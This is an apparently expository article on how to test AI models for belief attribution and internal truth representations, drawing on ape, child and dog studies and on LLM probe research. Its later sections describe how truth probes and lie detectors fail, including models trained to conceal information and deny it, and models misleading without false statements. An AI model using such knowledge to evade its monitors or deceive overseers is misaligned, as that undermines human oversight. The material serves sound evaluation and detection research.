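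Researchers should test the stories on people before testing any model. Each person should see only one version of a story, since comparing the steel and mesh versions would reveal what the story tests. Researchers might keep a story if at least 36 of the 40 people who see each version give the intended answer, and otherwise rewrite or drop it. They should set this rule before seeing the models' answers, because dropping stories afterward can unintentionally make a model look better or worse.

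The number of pairs matters too. With 20 independent pairs, random guessing gets five fully right on average, and ten or more only about 1.4% of the time. Reversed and reworded copies of one story provide much less evidence than the same number of different situations. They aren't independent, because an error about wire mesh will probably make a model fail them all.

To keep the stories new, researchers can write them after the model's training cutoff, search the web for their distinctive phrases, and run the model on a private computer where possible. A company that serves a model over the internet may keep the prompts, so it is safest to use each story sent to it only once. Nickel and colleagues plan to release their stories only to researchers who request access. This slows the stories' spread, but someone could still repost them.

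Researchers can also look for signs of exposure by giving the model published and new stories of the same kind. Suppose it gets 95% of the published transparent-bag pairs fully right but only 60% of the new ones, while people find the two sets equally easy. The gap would suggest that the model had learned the published stories or their wording, and the 60% would be the better estimate of how well it solves the problem.

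## Designing a new situation that separates belief from cue

A story can be new to the model, free of hints and scored blind, and still contain a pattern that predicts the right answer. In most false-belief stories, for example, the mistaken character has left the room, which is why the crude rule about Sally and the word "left" could work.

Researchers who study chimpanzees have argued about this problem for decades. A low-ranking chimpanzee tends to avoid food that a dominant rival can see. It may be tracking what the rival sees, following a rule about where the rival's head points, or avoiding food whenever there is a clear line between the food and the rival's eyes. The psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that rules of this kind could explain such results. Blinding the experimenter doesn't help, because the rival itself provides the cue. In ordinary life, an animal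 that sees the food has its eyes pointed at it with nothing in the way, so all these explanations predict the same behaviour.

A new-situation test puts the subject in a situation outside its experience, built so that belief and cue-following predict different responses.

### The goggles test

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, proposed such a test in 1998, and Povinelli and Vonk later refined it. As Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) describe it in *The goggles experiment*, a chimpanzee first wears two pairs of mirrored goggles that differ on the outside only in the colour of their rims. It can see through one pair, say the red, but not the blue. Before the test, it never sees anyone else wear either pair. Then two people appear, one in each pair, and the chimpanzee can beg for food from either.

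A chimpanzee that uses its own experience to work out what others can see should beg from the person in red. One that responds only to heads, eyes and clear lines has no reason to prefer either person, since both people face it and the mirrors hide their eyes. The experimenter should swap the colours for half the animals, in case chimpanzees like red. Rewards also need care. If only the person in red hands over food, a chimpanzee could learn to choose red without thinking about what anyone sees.

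Few researchers have run the test. Vonk and Povinelli tested chimpanzees using buckets with opaque or see-through visors and reported negative results. Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks had more success with 18-month-old children, using blindfolds that all looked opaque from the outside. Children who had worn a blindfold they could see through were more likely to follow a blindfolded adult's gaze than children who had worn one that blocked their view.

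### Stealing food from under a screen

Karg and colleagues adapted the blindfold study for 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. For eight minutes, an experimenter held a mask between a chimpanzee's eyes and various toys and pieces of fruit. The mask was see-through on one day and opaque on the other. She then held an opaque mask to her own face and turned towards one of two toys. She always used the opaque mask for this step, so she could not give anything away by reacting to what she saw. In about 60% of trials, the chimpanzees looked at the toy she faced, whichever mask they had experienced.

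In a second experiment, 18 chimpanzees could steal food from either of two boxes while the experimenter sat opposite. One box had an opaque lid and the other had a black fly-screen lid. The chimpanzees could see through the screen when the lids were open, but both lids looked opaque from their side when closed. The experimenter could still see through the closed screen, and she pulled the food away if she saw a hand in the box. A chimpanzee that used its earlier experience of seeing through the screen to infer what she could see should therefore have stolen from the opaque box.

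The chimpanzees chose the opaque box about 56% of the time (p = .036). That is only one or two choices above chance in 24 trials, and 10 of the 18 animals chose it more than half the time. The experimenter looked down and kept her hands in her lap, so she probably gave no cue. The chimpanzees did not choose the opaque box more often in the second session than in the first, which suggests they had not learned from the rewards to prefer it.

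When the experimenter left the room, the chimpanzees showed no preference for an opaque lid, but the other lid in that condition was plainly transparent. The study did not test whether they would avoid the screen when alone, so a slight dislike of the screen could also have produced the 56%.

### Apes watching a film

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, showed apes a film and used an eye-tracker to record where they looked. In the film, an actor in a King Kong suit steals a stone from a man and hides it in one of two boxes. In one version, the man then leaves, and Kong moves the stone to the second box before taking it away. In the other, the man sees Kong move the stone and leaves before Kong takes it away. In both versions, the man returns and reaches towards the space between the boxes. The researchers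 noted which box the ape looked at first.

Because the stone has gone, an ape can't pass by looking at where it really is. The two versions also separate several other explanations, which predict first looks at these boxes:

| Explanation | Man misses the move | Man sees the move |
|---|---|---|
| The ape works out where the man believes the stone is | first box | second box |
| The ape looks at the first hiding place | first box | first box |
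| The ape looks at the last hiding place | second box | second box |
| The ape expects people to search where they last saw a thing | first box | second box |

Of the 30 apes that watched this film, 22 looked at one of the boxes, and 17 of those looked first at the box where the man should have believed the stone was (p = .016). Most apes looked first at that box in both versions of the film (9 to 3 and 8 to 2). The result was weaker for a similar film in which Kong hid in a haystack. There, 20 of 30 apes looked first at the predicted haystack, which could have happened by chance (p = .098).

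The results count against the two explanations in the middle of the table, but they can't separate the first from the last, because both predict the same looks. Krupenye and colleagues acknowledged that the apes could have been following a rule that people search for things where they last saw them.

Heyes (2017), in *Apes Submentalise*, argued that the apes may not have been following the story. The man wore a striking green shirt, and when he came back, the green could have reminded the apes of where the stone had been when they last saw green on the screen. This would require only ordinary memory and attention, which work the same way for people and objects, and an ape relying on them would look at the same boxes as an ape that understood beliefs. Heyes suggested replacing the actors with coloured shapes that made the same movements. If the apes still looked at the "correct" box, nobody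 would need to credit them with understanding the man.

Krupenye and colleagues ran this control in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017). The apes watched the important events but made far fewer anticipatory looks and showed no significant tendency to look at the correct location. This is some evidence against Heyes's explanation, but it would be stronger if the apes had looked just as often and split their looks equally between the two places, because a tendency is harder to detect in a few looks. The control also can't test the rule that people search where they last saw things, since the film with shapes has no people.

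### Combining the film with the goggles

In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tested 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans with a white cloth barrier. For 23 of them, the barrier was opaque. The other 24 had one that looked the same from a distance but was see-through up close. On a later day, both groups watched the same film, in which the man hides behind a barrier of this kind while Kong moves the object and then removes it.

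Apes that had found the barrier opaque should expect the man to search the first box. Apes that had seen through it should expect him to know that the object is gone, so they have no reason to look at one box more than the other. The green shirt can't explain a difference between the groups because both saw the same shirt at the same moments. The rule about where people last saw things can't explain it either, unless the ape uses its own experience to decide what the man saw.

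The researchers measured looking during the six seconds of the man's reach:

looking score = (time on first box − time on second box) / (time on both boxes).

Only 30 of the apes looked at either box. The 13 in the opaque group preferred the first box (p = .019), while the 17 in the see-through group had no clear preference. The groups' preferences differed significantly (p = .033), but the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first, which was the main measure in the 2016 study.

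This evidence is encouraging but not strong. Using two measures gives two chances to get a significant result by luck. The usual correction would lower the threshold from .05 to .025, and the difference between groups would not meet it. Kano and colleagues point out that total looking time has been the more consistent measure in studies of people, which is a reasonable ground for preferring it. The result would be more convincing if another research team obtained it with that measure chosen in advance.

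Kano and colleagues report that several attempts to replicate the original film studies with children and adults failed for the version in which the actor misses the move. In some of these attempts, people tended to look at the last place the object had been, one of the simple strategies in the table. The apes in the opaque group did not do this, and their looking times agreed with those from the earlier ape study.

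### Dogs that remembered the screens

A subject can fail a goggles test because it has forgotten which barrier is which. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) checked for this with pet dogs. They put a transparent screen in one tunnel and an opaque screen in another, and let the dogs find out which was which. An experimenter then hid behind the tunnels and made chopping noises with a knife and board. Of the 32 dogs in the first experiment, 23 went first to the tunnel with the transparent screen, the only one that let them see what she was doing.

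The same dogs did not apply this knowledge to her. When she looked down a tunnel towards a bucket, they tended to look the same way, but whether she could see the bucket made no significant difference. In a second experiment, another 60 dogs could steal food she had forbidden them to eat. They hesitated longer when she was in the room than when she had left, but they were no more likely to start with the food she couldn't see.

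The check makes this failure more informative, because forgetting can't easily explain it. Poor motivation still might, since the dogs could eat both pieces of food and nothing happened if they started with the one she could see. The chimpanzees, in contrast, lost their food if the experimenter saw them reach for it.

### A language model that always assumed ignorance

Language models can also pass a test because of a regularity in its design. Strachan and colleagues' 2024 comparison of people and models included a test of faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. For example, a guest might complain that a cake tastes stale in front of the woman who baked it. The test then asks whether the guest knew that the woman had baked it.

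LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, seemed to do better than people on this test, while GPT-4 did badly. But the right answer was always that the speaker did not know. A model that always gave that answer would score 100%, the same as one that understood every story.

Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new versions of the stories, including some in which the speaker probably did know, and asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't. LLaMA2's apparent superiority disappeared and GPT-4 could tell the versions apart, so the original test had ranked the two models in the wrong order. The researchers concluded that LLaMA2's lead had probably come from a bias towards answering that people don't know things. GPT-4 had done badly on the original test because it tended not to commit to an answer when the story did not state outright what the speaker knew.

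These are old models, but the mistake is easy to repeat with any model unless the test includes speakers who did know.

### Swapping one part of a model between two stories

Researchers can replace part of a language model's internal processing and see whether its answer changes, which they can't do with an ape. Sahin and colleagues found that the same attention heads detect outdated beliefs and outdated photographs. They used such replacements to separate two things a head might carry: the answer itself, and whether the character's belief is out of date.

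They used pairs of stories. In one pair, the first story has a food truck move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane after Alice has driven away, and the second has it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. She will look for the truck on Elm Avenue in both stories, but her belief is out of date only in the first.

The researchers recorded a head's output at the end of the second story, then ran the model on the first story with that output in place of the head's own. If the head carries only the words "Elm Avenue", the swap should change nothing. If it carries the information that Alice is up to date, the swap should push the model towards the truck's current location in the first story, which is Juniper Lane. That answer is wrong in both stories, so the head can't simply have copied it across. The size of the push is

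effect of swap = (L_other − L_correct after the swap) − (L_other − L_correct before it),

where L is the raw score, called a logit, that the model gives each answer before turning the scores into probabilities.

Sahin and colleagues measured this effect for all 1,920 heads in Qwen2.5-14B. The heads that responded to outdated beliefs were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, and those that responded to a change of answer were mostly in later layers. They then repeated the procedure with photographs and with short computer programs. Each program either makes a separate copy of a list or gives the same list a second name, and then the list changes. The copy keeps the old value, much as a photograph does. The pattern of effects across heads was similar for beliefs and photographs (a correlation of .76) and for beliefs and programs (.87).

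To check that the heads shared a signal, the researchers took the average difference in 22 heads between outdated and up-to-date photographs and added it while the model read belief stories. This shifted the model's preference between the two places by 23.2 logits more than a random change of the same size. The corresponding difference from belief stories shifted it by 20.9, and the one from programs by 15.6. Transfer in other directions was weaker. When the model read programs, for example, the difference from belief stories had only 36% of the effect of the difference from programs.

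The belief and photograph stories contained a cue, because the outdated answer was always the place mentioned first. A head that tracked the order of the places would have looked as if it tracked outdated information. Only in the programs could the researchers vary the answer's position separately from whether the information was outdated. There, the heads' outputs tracked whether the list was a separate copy much more closely than they tracked the answer's position.

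The method shows that these heads influence the answer, but not that they determine it. In another experiment, the researchers removed the signal for outdated beliefs at a later layer. The heads that retrieve the answer then attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one, but the model still got 94.2% of false-belief stories right, down from 96.9%. Other parts of the model evidently also contribute, and some of them could be specific to beliefs. The study used only three story plots, each with two possible answers, so it can't show how the model would keep track of several characters with different beliefs.

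### Writing down the predictions first

Before running a test, researchers should write down what each rival explanation predicts and keep only tests on which the predictions differ, because a result that two explanations both predict can't be used to choose between them.

The goggles test could be adapted for a coding agent. The agent has two programs for viewing files, called Amber and Slate. Amber hides comments, the notes programmers write for each other in a file, and Slate shows them. Nobody tells the agent this, but it can find out by opening a few files in both. It then reads a file that lists a meeting in Room 4, with a comment that the meeting has moved to Room 9. A colleague, Ines, opens the same file in one of the viewers and has no other information. The experimenter asks the agent which room Ines will go to.

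| Explanation of the agent's answer | Slate shows comments | Amber hides comments | Names swapped: Amber shows comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works out what Ines could read | Room 9 | Room 4 | Room 9 |
| It says where the meeting really is | Room 9 | Room 9 | Room 9 |
| It assumes that other people miss things | Room 4 | Room 4 | Room 4 |
| It takes the word "Amber" as a warning | Room 9 | Room 4 | Room 4 |

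The first and last explanations predict the same answers in the first two conditions, so swapping the viewers' names is needed to separate those two explanations. Researchers should also swap the room numbers in half of the runs, in case the model is biased toward one of them.

Two further checks correspond to the controls in the animal studies. In a fresh session where the agent has had the same experience with the viewers, researchers can ask which viewer it would use to find comments, as Lonardo and colleagues did with the chopping noises. If it doesn't know, its answer about Ines is little evidence either way on whether it can attribute beliefs. They can also replace Ines with a program that saves whatever the viewer displays, then ask whether the saved file mentions Room 9. If the agent does equally well on this question, it may be tracking where text goes rather than what people believe.

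The test is less new to a language model than the goggles are to a chimpanzee. The model's training data includes many accounts of people who acted on incomplete documents, whereas Kano's apes had never seen anyone use the barrier.

Sometimes researchers can write the rival explanations as formulas that predict each move. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a game in which an employee chooses to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. One formula describes a player who repeats choices that were rewarded, the second a player who predicts the employer from past choices, and the third a player who also considers how the employer will react. The third fitted the human players best.

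Gemini 2.0 Flash earned an average of 14.2 points per round normally and 22.4 when it had to predict the employer's choice first, but its predictions were right less often than a coin toss, so the higher score was not evidence that it had understood its opponent. Fitting formulas to the individual choices is more informative than comparing scores, although it can only identify the best explanation among those the researchers thought to include.

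### Explanations invented afterwards

A sceptic can always invent another rule after seeing the results. Kano and colleagues give an example from their own experiment. The original rule was that people search for things where they last saw them. The revised rule is that people search in the last place to which they had a clear line of sight, and that some barriers don't block that line. An ape could learn this as a physical fact about the cloth without ever thinking of the man as seeing anything. Similarly, a sceptic could say that the coding agent has learned that Amber removes comments and that people act on the text in front of them.

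One reply is that these rules are no longer obviously simpler than attributing beliefs. An ape that follows the revised rule has to learn from its own experience how a barrier affects its view, then apply this to someone else. Someone who accepts this but still denies that the ape understands seeing may be disagreeing about what "seeing" means. The psychologist Gergely Csibra argued for a stricter standard, under which an animal has a concept of seeing only if it treats the result of seeing as a representation in another mind. No goggles test so far has met that standard.

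An explanation that someone adjusts to fit a result also gets less support from it than one that predicted it. With two possible answers in each of three conditions, the agent's usual answers could form eight patterns. Suppose a sceptic says in advance only that some cue will explain the results, and so treats all eight as equally likely. Someone else predicts Room 9, Room 4, Room 9 and gives that pattern an 80% chance. If it occurs, the odds should shift towards the specific prediction by a factor of

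0.8 / (1/8) = 6.4.

A sceptic can still find a cue-based rule that fits the result, but would have to use it to correctly predict the result of another test before the rule had as much support as the belief explanation.

Researchers who think apes understand minds can interpret results just as flexibly. When the chimpanzees ignored the properties of the mask, Karg and colleagues suggested that following a gaze may be too automatic to reveal what they understand, and that chimpanzees find colours difficult to use as cues. Either suggestion may be right, but no result can count against the theory if researchers treat successes as evidence of understanding and blame failures on the test. Researchers should therefore also say in advance which result would make them doubt that the subject has the ability.

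Some of the remaining explanations make their own predictions. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have proposed that infants have a simple system that records where someone last encountered an object, without representing beliefs in full. An animal with only this system could pass every test about an object that moves, but should fail when someone is mistaken about what an object is. Kano and colleagues recommend testing apes on such mistakes. They also cite evidence against the line-of-sight rule from a study in which chimpanzees gestured to people in mirrors, where someone can see the chimpanzee without looking straight at it.

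## Checking whether an internal measurement follows a cue

An agent's answer about Ines shows, at best, which beliefs it attributes to her. Researchers can ask a model what it takes to be true itself, but a model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained on people's ratings may repeat errors the raters can't spot. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed ignoring what the model writes and looking for its knowledge in its activations.

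A probe can also follow a cue, because activations carry information about a sentence's wording, its topic, the probability the model assigns to it, and whose opinion it reports, as well as whether it is true.

### How a probe for truth works

A researcher collects statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", labels each one true or false, and runs them through the model. The model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At one layer, the researcher records the activations at the end of the sentence, because a typical language model passes information only forwards and has not taken in the whole statement before then. These activations form a long list of numbers, *h*. The simplest probe computes

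p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w·h means multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The probe never sees the text, and the model itself does not change. Researchers often call *w* a truth direction, although all they know at this point is that it separates the statements they labelled true from those they labelled false.

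Other directions may separate true statements from false ones just as well. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that researchers have to train on statements whose truth nobody disputes. Such statements also tend to be widely believed, easy to check online and written in the style of Wikipedia. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would classify nearly all of them correctly but fail on unpopular truths, which are the interesting cases.

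Levinstein and Herrmann tested one such property, the absence of the word "not". They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe using LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta. After training on other topics, the probe classified 82.6% of scientific facts correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 40.8%. If "not" had no effect on the probe's output, the score would have been about 17%, so the word had some effect, but too little. Adding the original facts and hundreds of negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 52.6%.

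### Contrast-consistent search

Labels cause another difficulty, which is that people can supply them only for facts they know. Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to do without them. It starts from questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes out each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One version must be true and the other false, so a probe that reads truth should give them probabilities that add up to 1. CCS trains a probe to minimise the average over all questions of

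loss = [p(yes version) − (1 − p(no version))]² + [the smaller of p(yes version) and p(no version)]².

If the probe gives 0.9 to the yes version and 0.2 to the no version, the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The second term is needed because a probe that always answered 0.5 would be perfectly consistent and useless. With that term, it has a loss of 0.25. (The same term pushes every answer towards 0 or 1, so the outputs are not the model's degrees of belief.)

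One version also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To stop the probe from using this difference, the method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from the activations of each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions.

In early tests, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one option. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS did not. They argued that few other features in a language model would satisfy the same consistency conditions as truth.

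Many properties unrelated to truth also give a perfect loss. Let *h* be 1 if the question has some property, such as containing more than five words, and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe assigns probability *h* to the yes version and 1 − *h* to the no version, the first term of the loss is [*h* − *h*]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe that only detects whether the question has more than five words therefore achieves a perfect loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves this for every such property.

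Adding more rules of logic would exclude word-counting but not everything else. "True and commonly believed" also obeys the rule about negation, and a person's consistent but false beliefs obey all the rules. Representing such beliefs would help a model predict what different people will write.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The proof shows that a perfect probe for word-counting exists, but not that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS and two other label-free methods would find when prompts contained a distraction. They used activations from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, on film reviews that the methods were supposed to sort into positive and negative. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. The two other methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added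 word, as did many runs of CCS, some with 100% accuracy.

Real datasets seldom contain a stray word like "banana", so the next experiment used an opinion as the cue. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which was randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the right answer.

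Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than Alice's opinion. Another of their experiments is harder to explain by word matching. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and in the worked examples Alice always gave wrong answers for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. She expressed no opinion on the final text, but when it was about a company, almost half the runs of CCS gave the wrong answer she would have given. The two other methods mostly gave the right one.

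Levinstein and Herrmann's attempt to reproduce CCS failed more simply. On pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", the probe's accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score because researchers may swap the labels "true" and "false" afterwards. At the last layer the loss was very low, but the probe gave an average of 0.97 to plain sentences and 0.04 to negated ones. It had learned to detect "not", although subtracting each group's average activation should have prevented this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to fix the problem, acknowledges that after researchers remove the most prominent difference, the next most prominent one may not be knowledge either.

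### What newer probes still get wrong

The models in those experiments are long out of date. Researchers now mostly train truth probes with labels, on better models and more varied statements, and they can avoid some of the earlier failures.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." Between layers 4 and 10, the probes classified almost all new sentences of this kind correctly but got almost all negated ones wrong. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers worked on both kinds. A researcher who tested only sentences without negation would have had no reason to prefer the middle layers.

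The city probes still transfer poorly to other kinds of truth. They did much worse on arithmetic and on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Probes trained on arithmetic could detect whether a statement was correct, but only from later layers, so Poulis and colleagues doubt that a single direction represents truth in general.

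*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with a classifier that uses only the words of each statement. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, where the wording classifier scored 0.49. This is good evidence that the probes had learned more than wording. But when trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the probe for a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, close to the wording classifier's 0.00. The probe for a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55, barely better than chance.

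A probe meant to detect truth can also track whether an answer follows instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B questions such as "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets. They supplied a correct answer that broke the rule, "(13)", and a wrong one that followed it, "[11]". They measured how often a probe ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means the wrong answer always ranked higher. All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception scored 0.96 here but 0.00 when the prompt described a character with a false belief. Developers train models both to tell the truth and to follow instructions, which is probably why the two are hard to separate.

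The researchers trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer incorrectly, so that in those cases the obedient answer was false. It scored 1.00 on the bracket test and on two others, for likelihood and for a character's beliefs. This is encouraging but partly guaranteed, since they chose the training data to remove those cues. On Gemma 4, an open Google model, another group's probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored 0.17 on answers given in a role, such as that of a flat-earther. It must have followed some further cue, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that many remain to be found.

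In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), from AISI, tested lie detectors on models that researchers had trained to conceal something. One model treated the user as a woman when translating into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender. Two kinds of probe and a classifier based on answer probabilities had median accuracies of 81% to 85% on models prompted to lie, but only 50% to 65% on the trained ones. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They also found an error in the code that set the alarm threshold for a well-known deception probe. The probe was originally reported to catch at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones, but the corrected figure was 73%.

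The activations may still contain the information needed for a better probe. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found that a probe trained on role-play could nearly match probes trained on the test situations if it used only 8 to 15 well-chosen components of the activations. But the researchers needed labelled examples from the test situations to choose those components, and an experimenter would not have such examples when the truth is unknown. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that models can mislead people without stating anything false, so even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception.

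### Truth readings that reverse during a conversation

Most researchers train a probe on isolated statements and then want to use it in conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether its readings keep their meaning there. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each answer in turn and calculated

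margin = sum over questions of [score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer].

The margin is positive when the probe separates the answers correctly and negative when it reverses them. It was clearly positive with no earlier conversation, but became negative after a short exchange in which the user announced "opposite day" and the model gave two false answers.

The probe had apparently learned which answer was expected rather than which was factual. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and repeated the test with longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed positive throughout for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own answers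 changed in the same way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on general questions and from 78% to zero on chakra questions.

The researchers pasted in both conversations from a script as if the model had written them. A conversation the model really took part in had a similar effect, while science fiction stories changed the readings much less. The reversal was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of the model and hardly visible in a 4-billion one, so it may not go away as models grow. CCS did worse than the labelled probes, often scoring below chance after a conversation, even on general science.

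The study used few conversations, and its subjects, consciousness and chakras, are not typical. Still, it shows that a probe can be accurate on general facts while being wrong about the topic under discussion, so checking it only on general facts is not enough.

### Four checks on a probe

An easy first check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising words. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, while a simple linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the network's higher score on the random ones showed how much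 it could memorise. For a truth probe, a researcher could randomly label each city "true" or "false", so that every sentence about Paris, for example, counts as "true". A probe that learns these labels almost as well as the real ones may be recognising cities.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a high score on random labels is not due only to the probe, because the activations may make individual words easy to recognise. The gap between scores on real and random labels is therefore better for comparing probes than for measuring what a model represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, still describes the random-label score as a baseline.

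However, a control trained on random labels does not show whether a probe follows a real cue, because a probe that reads Alice's opinion would easily beat it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to a suspected cue. Its probes predicted which internal states, copied from a chain of thought, would lead a model to the right answer. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. The researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls, and position alone could not explain the difference.

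The next check is to plant a distractor, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and cross it with the truth. Suppose a researcher adds Alice's opinion at random to equal numbers of true and false statements, and the probe classifies these shares as true:

| | Alice thinks it is true | Alice thinks it is false |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 92% | 28% |
| False statements | 72% | 8% |

This probe mainly follows Alice's opinion. Changing her opinion moves the average from 82% to 18%, a difference of 64 points, while changing the truth moves it only 20 points, from 60% to 40%.

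The researcher should then ask the model whether the same statements are true, since suggestions can change a model's answers too. If the answers follow the truth while the probe follows Alice, the probe is at fault. If both follow Alice, the probe may be correctly detecting that the model has accepted her view. Expressing half the opinions without the words "true" and "false", for example as "Alice would bet against this", also helps, in case the probe is only responding to those words.

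The third check is whether the probe transfers to material unlike its training data. The test set should contain negations, reversed comparisons, translations and topics absent from the training set, and the researcher should choose the layer before seeing the test results. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) used negation to test answers to a question with no agreed answer. It compared models' statements about their own sentience with the readings of three classifiers, and checked whether both stayed consistent when the claim was negated. A probe meant for long conversations should also be tested in them.

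A probe can pass all three checks and still measure something the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster makes excellent predictions by reversing the uncle's tips, but those predictions are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle invests according to his own tips.

The last check is to change the activations and see whether behaviour changes. While the model reads "Canberra is the capital of Australia", a researcher can add a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations (*h* + *k*·*w*) or subtract it, then ask the model which city a visitor to the national parliament should book a hotel in. If the model uses this direction to represent truth, a push towards "false" should make it name Canberra less often. A push of the same size in a random direction should have much less effect,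 and the original push should not change unrelated answers.

The hotel question matters because a direction can change answers without representing truth. Lampinen and colleagues pushed along a direction that predicted whether the right answer was "yes". With no earlier conversation, this made the model say "yes" more often to every kind of question they tried. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it say "no" more often to questions about chakras. A direction that only favoured the word "yes" would pass a careless version of this check. Even a careful result holds only for the kind of context tested.

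### A change of belief or a change of role

If a truth probe's reading reverses during a conversation, this could mean that the model has changed what it takes to be true, that it represents what its current role would assert, or that the probe no longer measures the same property. In the first case the reading should change, just as people change their minds when they hear arguments, and a probe that showed no change would be faulty. The second case resembles an actor playing a flat-earther, who says false things without believing them.

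Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the readings follow the role the model is playing. In one script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the readings swing depending on which side the model is speaking for. Each new message adds only a little evidence, so a reasonable listener should not reverse its belief every time, although a very suggestible one might. Researchers could separate these explanations by stopping the transcript at one point and assigning the next speech to either side. The arguments in the prompt would be identical, so any difference in the readings would come from the role.

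They also ended the chakra conversation by asking the model to review it and report anything problematic, and the model then criticised its earlier replies. The readings moved part of the way back. But such a request, like "Are you sure?", implies that something was wrong, so the model may only have switched from playing a guru to playing a critic.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested roles more directly. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. For each character, they compared false statements the character would have believed, such as one about the aether that supposedly carried light, with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Since all the statements were false, only the character's opinion differed between the two groups. Prompting the model to play a character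 changed what it wrote but hardly moved the internal truth readings.

Training could move the readings further. The researchers scaled the readings so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also challenged the model on each false claim with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and asked it questions whose answers depended on the claim.

| Training | Shift in truth reading | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
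|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer training on the character's outlook | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice, which made the model broadly harmful | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

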